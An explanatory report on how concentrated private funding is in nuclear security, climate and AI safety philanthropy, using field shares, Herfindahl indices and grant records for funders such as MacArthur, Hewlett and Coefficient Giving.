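# Funder concentration in nuclear security, climate and AI safety philanthropy

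## What funder concentration is and how it is measured

Funder concentration is the degree to which a small number of donors supply the money for a field of work. Think tanks, campaign groups and research nonprofits rarely have paying customers, so many of them live on grants, and in a young or unpopular field most of those grants can come from one or two foundations. A dominant funder is one that gives far more to a field than any other, so that few grantees could replace its money. The field may owe its existence to such a funder. The same funder also has a large say in which questions anyone gets to work on full time. Nuclear security, climate change and AI safety have all drawn much of their private money from a few foundations, and the question is what that did to them while those foundations were still giving. (What happens after a funder leaves is a different question.)

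### Three fields and their funders

Foundations have funded nuclear security work outside government, including policy research, fellowships, public education, journalism and unofficial contacts between scientists of rival states. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation set up its programme in 1984 and chose December 2023 as the end date. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, the programme made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York started its programme, "Avoiding Nuclear War", in 1983. Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, puts Carnegie's spending on nuclear risk at some $250 million over four decades. The Ploughshares Fund, founded in 1981, works on a smaller scale. Longley reports that it made just under $3 million in grants between March and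 the autumn of 2020.

Climate philanthropy is much larger. The Hewlett Foundation's *Global Climate Initiative Strategy* (2024) gives a worldwide total of over $4 billion a year, more than triple the level five years before. Hewlett funds research, education, advocacy, organising and communications, mainly on China, the United States, the European Union and India. Its climate giving has grown more slowly than the field, so its share has shrunk. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which also grew out of the Hewlett-Packard fortune, was another early backer. Both have also relied on regranters, which pass funders' money on as grants. The best known is the ClimateWorks Foundation. Jeff Bezos launched the Bezos Earth Fund in 2020 with a pledge of $10 billion.

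AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, is the youngest of the three fields. Its main funder has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures gives through a separate grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first grants in the field to 2015 and says the early ones funded training and new research centres. One of them, in 2019, was $250,000 for a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Other funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder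 Jaan Tallinn finances, but Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from a platform that itself makes grants in the field, calls Coefficient the biggest "by far".

### Field share and the Herfindahl index

The simplest measure is field share, which is one funder's giving divided by all the giving counted in the field. The result depends heavily on which grants are counted. MacArthur was giving around $20 million a year to nuclear work in the late 2010s. The Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, recorded about $240 million of peace and security grants for 2018, and MacArthur's nuclear money comes to about 8% of that. The group classed $37 million of the total as nuclear, and MacArthur's share of that smaller figure is more than half. All these numbers are in Longley. The comparison is rough because the $20 million is a yearly average, but a more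 exact figure would not close the gap between the two shares.

Competition authorities face the same difficulty. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials define a "relevant market" before they calculate each firm's share of it. No authority sets that boundary for philanthropy, so each analyst chooses their own.

Field share describes a single funder. For a whole field, analysts can use the Herfindahl index, economists' measure of how concentrated an industry is. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* calculates it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. The result ranges from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a market with only one firm.

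In a hypothetical field, five funders give $60 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million a year. The total is $100 million, so the largest funder's share is 60%. The squares of the five percentage shares are 3,600, 400, 100, 25 and 25, which add up to an index of 4,150.

Squaring gives large funders extra weight, so the first funder supplies 60% of the money but accounts for 87% of the index. If forty funders giving $1 million each replaced the other four, the index would fall only to 3,640, which seems right if the concern is the largest funder's power. The Department of Justice's threshold for high concentration, anything above 1,800, is of little use here because it is meant for judging company mergers, and even five funders of equal size would score 2,000.

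The score also depends on how the analyst groups the money. Researchers have applied the index to the income of individual nonprofits since 1991. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) compares two imaginary organisations, one with income streams of $1, $49 and $50 and the other with $25, $25 and $50. Combining the first two streams gives both organisations a score of 5,000, which hides the difference between them. With all three streams kept separate, they score 4,902 and 3,750. The paper then calculates the index for 103,701 American nonprofits, dividing their income into three, four, seven and thirteen streams, and finds that the coarser groupings often hid or weakened the index's relationship with financial health.

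Measuring funder concentration requires records that name the donors. Even thirteen income streams would not be enough, because the streams are types of income, such as donations, membership dues and interest. The donations category in American tax data combines gifts from individuals with grants from foundations, so a think tank that gets all its income from one foundation can look the same as one with a thousand donors.

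### Grantee dependence

Grantee dependence is the share of one organisation's income that comes from one funder, and it can be high even when that funder's field share is low. In the invented field above, the third funder gives only 10% of the money. If $4 million of its $10 million goes to a research institute with an income of $5 million, it supplies 80% of the institute's income. The institute's director then has more reason to worry about this funder's opinion than about that of the funder with 60% of the field.

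If grantees have no income from outside the field, their average dependence on a funder, weighted by grantee size, equals that funder's share of the field. If a funder provides 60% of the field's funding, some grantees must therefore get at least 60% of their income from it, though it can still be a minor backer of others. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that once housed the project that became Open Philanthropy, reports a 20% cap on the share of its operating expenses that Coefficient and Good Ventures cover.

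The percentage alone does not show how dependent a grantee is. An institute that gets 80% of its income from one foundation is fairly secure if three others are eager to step in. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's 1978 book founded resource dependence theory. As López Rodríguez (2019) summarises it, an organisation is dependent only if someone else has concentrated control of a resource it needs to survive. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes a practical test, under which a field is too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder when the main one leaves. Lewars runs a donor advisory and a small fund, and discloses that this gives him an interest in arguing for more funders. The test is still a good one, but it is hard to apply because grant records don't show which grants other funders would have made.

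American tax law contains a cruder test. A public charity must generally get at least a third of its support from the general public over a five-year period, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains that gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. If the institute above got its other 20% from small donors, its public support would be 22%. That is less than a third, but the IRS can accept as little as 10% from an organisation that keeps working to attract public money. The 2% limit generally does not apply to grants from publicly supported charities. A large donor's money may therefore count in full if it passes through a regranter of that kind, so an institute can meet the test while depending on one donor.

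### Donors, grantmakers and advisers

Regranters also complicate the other measures, because one party provides the money and another decides where it goes. There are three roles to distinguish: the donor owns the money, the grantmaker decides on the grant, and the adviser recommends it. One foundation can fill all three roles, but when different parties fill them, a field can be concentrated in one role without being concentrated in the others.

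Suppose the second funder in the invented field is a regranter that received $15 million of its $20 million from the first. The $100 million total then counts that $15 million twice. The field receives only $85 million, which can sensibly be divided among the funders in two ways.

| What the analyst counts | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Every grant, including the one to the regranter | 60% | 4,150 |
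| Original money, by donor | 71% | 5,225 |
| Final grants, by who decided on them | 53% | 3,564 |

The same transactions make the first funder look stronger or weaker depending on whether the concern is who supplies the money or who decides where it goes. This problem also occurs in real lists of funders. Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows of its table, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

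In AI safety, funding is sometimes more concentrated than grantmaking decisions and sometimes less. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), so the donor and grantmaker were nearly one. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, out of more than $1 billion across all its causes. This makes the funding less concentrated but leaves the decisions with Coefficient, except that outside donors can choose which of its funds to support. In the announcement *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, it accepts that their choices may differ from the split it considers best.

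Moskovitz has also begun to give through other routes. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, in which twelve part-time recommenders assessed the applications. He is also a named funder of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that works in a similar way. A list of donors would show that Moskovitz funds a good part of Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, which a list of grantmakers would show as three sources.

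Advice is the hardest of the three to detect. Most of the money Longview Philanthropy moves comes from wealthy donors who make the grants it recommends. If twenty donors all followed one adviser, grant databases would still show them as twenty independent funders.

In climate philanthropy, the roles separate in a more familiar way. The Hewlett Foundation funds the Tara Climate Foundation in Asia and the African Climate Foundation. It also joins other funders in pooled ventures such as Invest in Our Future, which promotes the use of American climate laws and which Hewlett both funds and advises.

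### What would count as an effect

Concentration might affect a field's agenda, the independence of its organisations, and its intellectual diversity. These are separate outcomes and need different evidence.

A shift in topics can be evidence that a dominant funder influences a field's agenda. If the funder announces a priority, and grants and then publications move towards it while neighbouring subjects shrink, the funder probably contributed to the shift, especially if the same researchers changed subject. If the funder were only following a trend, publications would shift before it announced the priority.

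Whether a grantee is independent depends on what it would have said or done with different money. The clearest evidence is a documented case, such as a report altered at a funder's request or a grant withdrawn after criticism. Self-censorship, where a grantee omits a view or a question without being asked because a funder might dislike it, leaves no such record, so researchers have to rely on what grantees tell them. Lewars recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is one person's anecdote, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a plan, which would be needed to establish self-censorship.

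A funder can reduce a field's intellectual diversity through its choice of whom to fund, even if it doesn't change what anyone writes. This is known as perspective filtering. Detecting it requires comparing the views of funded people with those of people who wanted funding and did not get it. A large funder may well increase diversity if it supports people from outside the field's usual professions, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it funded lawyers, biologists, artists and peace activists at a time when they had little part in nuclear policy.

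All of this is hard to establish, mainly because funders pick grantees who already agree with them. If a think tank's staff share the views of the foundation that pays them, the foundation may have changed their minds or chosen them for their views. A survey taken after the grant cannot distinguish between these explanations. This selection problem is worst for claims about independence. In research on intellectual diversity, selection is itself the subject, and it would be a mistake to treat it as pressure on individual grantees.

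The way these funders choose grantees makes the problem worse. MacArthur took nuclear applications by invitation only, according to Longley, and Coefficient Giving usually finds its AI safety grantees through its own research. Without an open competition, researchers have no list of narrow losers to compare with the narrow winners. Coefficient also writes that for many of its best grants it had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate the organisation. When a group did not exist before its funding, nobody can check whether it changed its views after taking the money.

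None of these fields can be compared with an otherwise similar field that grew up with twenty mid-sized funders. Comparing the three with each other helps a little, but they differ in age, size and government spending. Conditions in a field can also cause concentration rather than result from it. MacArthur entered nuclear security because it thought the field was underfunded, so its large share was partly a result of other donors' lack of interest.

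The remaining evidence is testimony about what would have happened otherwise, and the people best placed to give it usually have a stake in the answer. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member in the 1980s, doubts that anyone else would have paid for one of the foundation's boldest projects, which put American scientists on a Soviet warship to take joint measurements. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety organisations like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Both men may be right, but Berger's claim is about philanthropy in general and leaves open whether several medium-sized funders would have built the same organisations, or different ones.

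## Grant records in nuclear security and climate

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear security. People in the field have since estimated that it supplied from about a third to more than half of their funding. In climate philanthropy, a few foundations clearly led the field, but it is hard to find a period in the grant records when any one of them gave far more than the others.

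### MacArthur's share of nuclear funding

Bender (2021), in Politico's *‘A big blow’*, quotes Matthew Bunn as saying that MacArthur provided "something like 40 to 55 percent" of non-government funding for nuclear policy worldwide, the highest of three estimates. Bunn directs the Project on Managing the Atom, a nuclear policy programme at Harvard. Joan Rohlfing, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to secure nuclear materials, has cited around 45%, which she described as MacArthur's own estimate. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) supports a lower figure. It uses data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, which Toma has led. In that data, MacArthur gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the roughly $47 million a year from all private philanthropy.

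Part of the gap comes from the choice of years. Longley's figure of around $20 million a year covers only the years since 2015. Bender, writing nine months later, counts 231 grants worth more than $100 million over the same period. Toma's average also includes 2014, when MacArthur spent only about $10 million on nuclear work, according to GiveWell's review of the field. Averaging one year at $10 million with six years totaling $100 million gives just under $16 million a year, so the $15 million and $20 million figures may well describe the same grants. If MacArthur gave $20 million of a $47 million field total, its share would be 43%, close to the foundation's own estimate and within Bunn's range.

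The field total is much harder to establish. Most of the recent figures are based on grant records that Candid, formerly the Foundation Center, collects with the Peace and Security Funders Group. The two organisations publish a summary, the Peace and Security Funding Index, and run an online database, the Peace and Security Funding Map. Longley's 2018 figure of $37 million comes from the Index. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, gives $83.7 million for the same year and cites the Map.

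Government grants could account for some of the difference. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group list the US government among the funders that the Map covers in their description of the *Peace and Security Funding Index*. Users can exclude government grants, and Manifold does not state whether its figure includes them.

Late reporting could explain more of it. Candid adds late-reported grants to the Map but doesn't update an edition of the Index after publication. The 2018 figures look incomplete. Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016) records $283 million of peace and security grants for 2013. The total was $351 million for 2015, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The World Is Getting More Dangerous*, and $435 million for 2017, according to Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding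 Index* (2019). For 2018 it was only about $240 million. The Howard G. Buffett Foundation was the largest funder in 2017, with $55.4 million, and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation was third, with $30.1 million, but neither is among the top three for 2018. Both may have cut back, but it is more likely that Candid narrowed its definition or did not yet have all the grants. If some nuclear grants were also missing, the $37 million figure is too low, and MacArthur's share of more than half, which is based on it, is too high. The Map also has the larger nuclear total for 2017, at $72.9 million compared with $48.1 million in the Index.

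The Index can also overcount funding. When a grant fits several issues, Candid adds its full value to each, so a $5 million grant on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons could add $5 million to the nuclear total and another $5 million to the cybersecurity total. For 2017, the three main categories add up to $548.5 million, although the grants came to $435.4 million.

Two figures for MacArthur and three for the field produce six different shares.

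| Nuclear total for one year | MacArthur at $15 million | MacArthur at $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $37 million (Index, 2018) | 41% | 54% |
| $47 million (Toma's average) | 32% | 43% |
| $83.7 million (Map, 2018) | 18% | 24% |

The middle row deserves the most trust, because it averages several years and Toma knew the data well. The bottom row relies on a number whose scope nobody has explained. The Index also provides a rough upper limit on MacArthur's share. In 2017 MacArthur gave $26.0 million to all peace and security work, which would be 54% of the Index's nuclear total even if all of it was nuclear. The same calculation for 2013 gives at most 45%. The top of Bunn's range is therefore about at this limit, and between a third and 45% is a more reasonable estimate for the late 2010s.

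### How recent MacArthur's lead was

Ten years earlier, MacArthur had no clear lead. The Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* covers 91 foundations and lists $75.6 million of their grants under "controlling and eliminating weaponry", which mostly meant nuclear weapons. MacArthur gave $15.97 million of this and Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $15.93 million, or 21% each. The Ploughshares Fund gave 13%. The Herfindahl index for the category is about 1,300. If MacArthur's share were 45%, it alone would add 2,025 points.

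The single years look very different.

| Share of weaponry grants | 2008 | 2009 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | 29% | 12% | 21% |
| Carnegie | 14% | 29% | 21% |

In any single year of the data, the largest funder has twice the share of the next largest, but which funder leads depends on the year. This is because the group recorded each grant in full in the year the foundation authorised it, even if the foundation paid it out over several years. The field is also so small that one grant can move the totals. In 2008, a single $3 million grant from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation to NTI made up 7.5% of that year's weaponry funding.

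MacArthur's share also depends on which organisations count as funders. The 2008–2009 figures exclude individuals, governments and foundations' spending on their own programmes. They also exclude NTI's grants (over $3.8 million authorised in 2009) because NTI mainly runs its own projects. GiveWell later estimated that foundations spent about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons work, including about $10 million each from MacArthur and Carnegie. NTI spent about 90% of its $17–18 million budget on nuclear weapons, and most of that budget came from sources other than foundations. Adding NTI's nuclear spending to the total would cut MacArthur's share from a third to about 22%, or slightly more because some of NTI's money came from the same foundations. There is a good case for leaving NTI out if the question is where a think tank could apply for a grant, since NTI's grants usually resembled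 contracts for projects it had designed itself, but a weaker one if the question is who had the resources to shape the field.

MacArthur's lead grew partly because other funders left. The Ford Foundation announced the end of its international security programme in 2009. By about 2015 the Sloan Foundation had left the nuclear field and Hewlett was leaving. The three had supplied almost a quarter of the weaponry grants in 2008–2009. Without their grants, and with all other giving unchanged, MacArthur's share would have been 28% instead of 21%. MacArthur then made nuclear security one of its "big bets", and its giving rose well above $10 million a year. Carnegie planned around $8 million of nuclear grants for 2020, about half of MacArthur's yearly average.

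MacArthur was therefore a dominant funder for perhaps six or seven of the nearly forty years it funded nuclear work. For at least some of the earlier years, a grantee that fell out with MacArthur could turn to Carnegie, a foundation of about the same size, if Carnegie liked its work. A change in the field's research during the 1990s or 2000s would thus need an explanation other than MacArthur's size.

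Carnegie now calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder in nuclear security. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reports over 600 nuclear security grants in four decades, worth more than $160 million. Longley's figure for roughly the same period was about $250 million, but it included nuclear work under several of Carnegie's programmes. The 2025 announcement covers seven grants of up to $500,000 each. Carnegie also leads a new consortium of private funders.

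These records are not enough to calculate Carnegie's current share. Its planned $8 million for 2020 was 24% of the $33.5 million that Manifold lists for that year. Manifold's series ends in 2021, at $27.2 million, and late reporting may make the fall since 2018 look steeper than it was. Toma reports that in 2022 Longview Philanthropy expected to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security, so Carnegie may not be far ahead of the next funder, or ahead at all.

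### How much nuclear grantees depended on MacArthur

The best figures for individual grantees date from July 2021, just after MacArthur's announcement. Managing the Atom, Bunn's programme at Harvard, told Politico that it had relied on MacArthur for more than half of its funding. The Arms Control Association, a Washington think tank, had a one-year MacArthur grant of $400,000, or 25% of its $1.6 million budget. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, had received $700,000 two years earlier and had an annual budget of $2.8 million. The grant would also equal 25% of the budget if it covered one year, but Bender does not give its length. Tierney (2021) told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in a letter, *‘A big blow’: Loss of a major funder*, that MacArthur had been giving the center $335,000 a year. This was its largest grant and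 about 28% of its budget of around $1.2 million.

NTI was one of the biggest recipients of MacArthur's nuclear grants, but Rohlfing told Politico that they made up only a small share of its budget.

These are the organisations that a reporter happened to call, plus one that was asking its supporters for money, and all of them had reason to stress their loss. Even so, three of the five got only 25–28% of their money from a foundation that probably supplied a third or more of the field's. Such groups also raise money from individuals, while Candid's records cover only institutional funders. A university programme or a small research group without members doesn't have that income to fall back on, which may partly explain why Managing the Atom depended on MacArthur so much more.

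Toma examined the whole field using a diagram, based on the group's nuclear data for 2014–2020, that links each funder to its grantees. It shows MacArthur supporting some of the largest organisations, along with a cluster of others that had few major funders. Toma calls MacArthur a "keystone" on this basis. The diagram is good evidence that some organisations had no obvious alternative funder, but it gives no percentages. It may also exaggerate their dependence on MacArthur, since an organisation funded mainly by a university or individual gifts would look the same as one funded mainly by MacArthur.

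The kind of funding matters as well as the amount. Toma describes MacArthur's grants as large, multi-year and generally flexible. In 2013, general operating support made up only 20% of peace and security grant dollars, and just over a third of the funders gave any. If an organisation replaces $300,000 of flexible funding with $300,000 for a particular project, it still has to find money for rent and the director's salary. Toma also describes grantees on "philanthropic life-support", whose only funder keeps them open, sometimes out of habit or loyalty to staff, but never gives them enough to do the job well.

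### Climate money and the regranters

In climate philanthropy the largest sums passed through regranters. *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) calls the ClimateWorks Foundation and the Energy Foundation the two biggest financiers of climate work. Since 2008, ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million, mostly from big foundations that wanted experts to choose the grants. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and MacArthur had set up the Energy Foundation in 1991, and Hewlett and Packard joined later, so grantees could submit one application instead of several.

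Gunther guesses that all climate giving was between $600 million and $1.2 billion a year. The two regranters' income averaged roughly $220 million a year over the decade, which would be between about a fifth and somewhat more than a third of that total. Two organisations that regrant other donors' money may therefore have decided where a large part of the world's climate philanthropy went.

Some of this money can appear twice in the records. In 2015, for example, the MacArthur Foundation awarded the Energy Foundation a three-year grant of $3 million. That money counts towards MacArthur's climate giving, and again towards the Energy Foundation's when it passes the money on.

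The most useful records are in Nisbet (2018), *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*. He compiled records of 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015 for climate and energy work in the United States. The 19 include both regranters, the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, he did not double count the grants made to them, so his total needs no correction. But his ranking needs correcting to show whose money it was, because Hewlett's figure leaves out what it gave through the regranters, which is listed under their names.

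| Funder | US grants, 2011–2015 | Share of all 19 | Share without the regranters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Foundation (regranter) | $95.8 million | 17.2% | |
| Hewlett | $70.2 million | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| Kresge | $69.5 million | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| MacArthur | $53.3 million | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Doris Duke | $42.0 million | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Packard | $23.5 million | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| ClimateWorks (regranter) | $18.4 million | 3.3% | |

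The last column would show each donor's true share if the regranters' donors had contributed in the same proportions as they gave directly, but they almost certainly did not. If every dollar the regranters gave out had come from Hewlett, its share would have been 33%. This is an upper limit, since several other foundations also funded the regranters. Hewlett's real share of the money in the sample was between 13% and 33%, and Nisbet's data don't allow a narrower range.

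Another weakness of the ranking is that Nisbet had only two years of grants for ClimateWorks and for Bloomberg's foundation. Bloomberg comes ninth with $23.7 million, but that is nearly $12 million a year, more than MacArthur averaged over five years. One of Nisbet's notes seems to apply the ClimateWorks gap to the Energy Foundation too, although the Energy Foundation's row shows all five years. If the note is right, the Energy Foundation, already the largest funder in the sample, gave more than the ranking shows. Nisbet also chose the 19 foundations for their prominence or distinctive approach, so a funder's share of the sample is bound to be higher than its share of all US climate giving.

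Even with these doubts, the sample is less concentrated than nuclear funding was. Its Herfindahl index is about 910, compared with 1,300 for weaponry grants in 2008–2009. But if Hewlett had supplied all the regranters' money, the index would be about 1,540.

Some parts of the field did have a dominant funder, at least among the 19 foundations Nisbet studied. Kresge provided $12.9 million of the $18.7 million for carbon-neutral cities and green regional economies, and about two thirds of the money for local adaptation to climate change. The Energy Foundation provided $14.5 million of the nearly $16 million for public education about renewable energy. For a group that wanted to help a city prepare for floods, Kresge was the obvious foundation to ask, despite Hewlett's size.

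Some climate groups also appear to have depended heavily on one or two funders. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave under 5% of the money in Nisbet's sample, but it supplied all of the $20 million recorded for the Alliance for Climate Protection, the second-largest recipient. Hewlett and the Energy Foundation together gave at least $16.3 million of the $17.7 million recorded for the Partnership Project, which ran campaigns for the major environmental groups. The sample does not include gifts from individuals or other foundations, so these organisations probably depended less on those funders than the figures suggest.

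Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of all the money, but their grants in his table add up to $230 million, which is 41%. The Sierra Club alone received $48.9 million.

### Was Hewlett ever dominant?

The best evidence that Hewlett once dominated climate funding covers only one year. The Peace and Security Funders Group's report on 2008–2009 compares its own small field with climate, citing the Foundation Center's count of $897 million in climate grants by American foundations in 2008. The report says $500 million of this came from Hewlett, which by these figures is a 56% share.

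The figure probably has the same fault as the 2008 figure for MacArthur's nuclear grants. Hewlett and its allies founded ClimateWorks that year with plans to invest more than $1 billion, so the $500 million was most likely a commitment to ClimateWorks over several years that the Foundation Center recorded in a single year. If it were spread evenly over five years, Hewlett's share in 2008 would have been about 20%. ClimateWorks would also have decided the final use of the money, so Hewlett's position was stronger as a donor than as a grantmaker.

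Ten years later Hewlett was still a leading funder but well short of a majority. In 2017 it announced that it would spend $600 million on climate change. According to the conclusion of Nisbet's review, it would spend the money over the next decade, or $60 million a year. If Hewlett meant to spend it all in the five years from 2018 to 2023, the rate was $120 million a year. Based on Gunther's range for all climate giving, Hewlett's share would be 5% to 10% at the slower rate and 10% to 20% at the faster one. *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 29 large foundations pledged $4 billion over five years at a summit in 2018. Hewlett's $600 million is 15% of that amount.

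The total then grew much faster than Hewlett's giving. The Hewlett Foundation's 2024 figure of over $4 billion a year comes from ClimateWorks' 2023 report on funding trends, and Hewlett adds that climate still receives only 2% of philanthropy worldwide. The total had more than tripled in five years, so it must have started at about $1.3 billion or less, which fits the top of Gunther's range. Spending of $120 million a year would be 3% of $4 billion. Hewlett says its climate funding has increased, but it would need to give $400 million a year to reach 10%. If any single donor could dominate the field now, it is more likely to be the Bezos Earth Fund, whose $10 billion pledge would come to $1 billion a year if paid out evenly over ten years.

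A small group of foundations comes much closer to the definition. In 2006 Hewlett and several others hired a consulting firm to write *Design to Win*, a plan for climate philanthropy published in 2007. Nisbet names nine funders that paid for ClimateWorks or coordinated their giving around the plan. The eight in his sample gave $341 million between 2011 and 2015, or 61% of the total. Treating them as a single funder raises the Herfindahl index from about 910 to almost 4,000.

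This probably overstates how united they were. Nisbet built his sample around the group, which inflates its share, and by 2011 its members were no longer following one plan. Kresge was putting much of its money into cities and Doris Duke into wildlife and land. The group looked most like a dominant funder in the late 2000s, when, in Gunther's account, foundations and green groups backed one tightly managed campaign for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited American emissions. A climate organisation that thought the campaign was a mistake could have approached Hewlett, Packard, ClimateWorks or the Energy Foundation, but all four were following the same plan. The ninth member, the Sea Change Foundation, is missing from Nisbet's sample because he could find no public record of its grants, so the group's total is incomplete.

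## Grant records in AI safety

AI safety is the most concentrated of the three fields. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the counted grants for 2025, a larger share than any estimate for MacArthur in nuclear security or Hewlett in climate. Its share for 2026 looks smaller, mainly because the total includes grants that other funders have only said they hope to make.

### The sums

The 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin has the fullest list of funders. It gives each funder's grants for 2025 and expected grants for 2026. Manifund tries to count only AI safety grants when a funder supports several causes, and it warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

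| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
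| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | about 5,400 | about 3,300 |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. AISTOF, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023, tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The GTR fund belongs to a foundation in Berlin. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

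Coefficient's squared share makes up 96% of the 2025 index, so the index adds little to the share itself. The other funders matter more in 2026, when they expect to give a total of $852 million, up from $157 million in 2025. About half of that would come from five funders with no grants or no figure for 2025.

### How firm is the 2025 figure?

The $409 million can be checked against Coefficient's public database. It is the sum of $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The GCR fund supports general work on catastrophic risks, so some of its grants have little to do with AI. Excluding all of its grants lowers Coefficient's share to 67% and the index to about 4,800. That probably excludes too much, since such work often includes training people for AI safety.

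Coefficient Giving itself reports, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for a field). This would be 69% of the total, but the description doesn't mention policy. Coefficient's AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to its 2026 job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If the $351 million excludes that money, Coefficient gave at least $491 million and its share was 76%.

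I would not put much weight on the higher figure.

The head of the governance team recommended one of the post's example AI grants, so the $351 million probably covers policy as well.

The bulletin also omits some funders. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund leaves the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.1 million of grants for 2025, out of the table. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 for meetings between leading scientists on AI risk, a small sign that an older climate funder has taken an interest. Adding these amounts, and assuming all of Astralis's $30 million fell in 2025, lowers Coefficient's share to 68%.

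There must be many more small donors. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post for a grants database built by Manifund, counted over 700 funders in August 2026, and the number had passed 800 by November. Trace can't settle the question, though. Manifund says that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that don't report are guesses. The $15 million for AISTOF matches one of those guesses, and Trace itemises only 9% of that fund's lifetime giving.

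Still, Coefficient's share would fall below half only if the bulletin had missed $252 million of grants in 2025, more than four times what Longview gave.

AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that money is counted in two rows, but removing the duplicate changes Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point. The timing of grants distorts the shares more. Coefficient's $25.6 million award to BlueDot in 2025, for example, covers three years. Entering such awards in full in their first year, as with the nuclear grants of 2008 and 2009, makes a fast-growing funder look larger than its yearly payments would.

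### Why 2026 is less certain

Coefficient's own pages differ on what its $1 billion covers. The job notice gives it as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together, as does Manifund. But Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, expects about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). According to the September post, the most recent of the three, AI work is on track for over $1 billion, and biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far.

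The September figure is the most reliable because Coefficient had made eight months of grants by then. It is also consistent with Coefficient's expected total spending for the year, which Smith puts at $2 billion. If the $1 billion did include $150 million for biosecurity, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding would be 50%.

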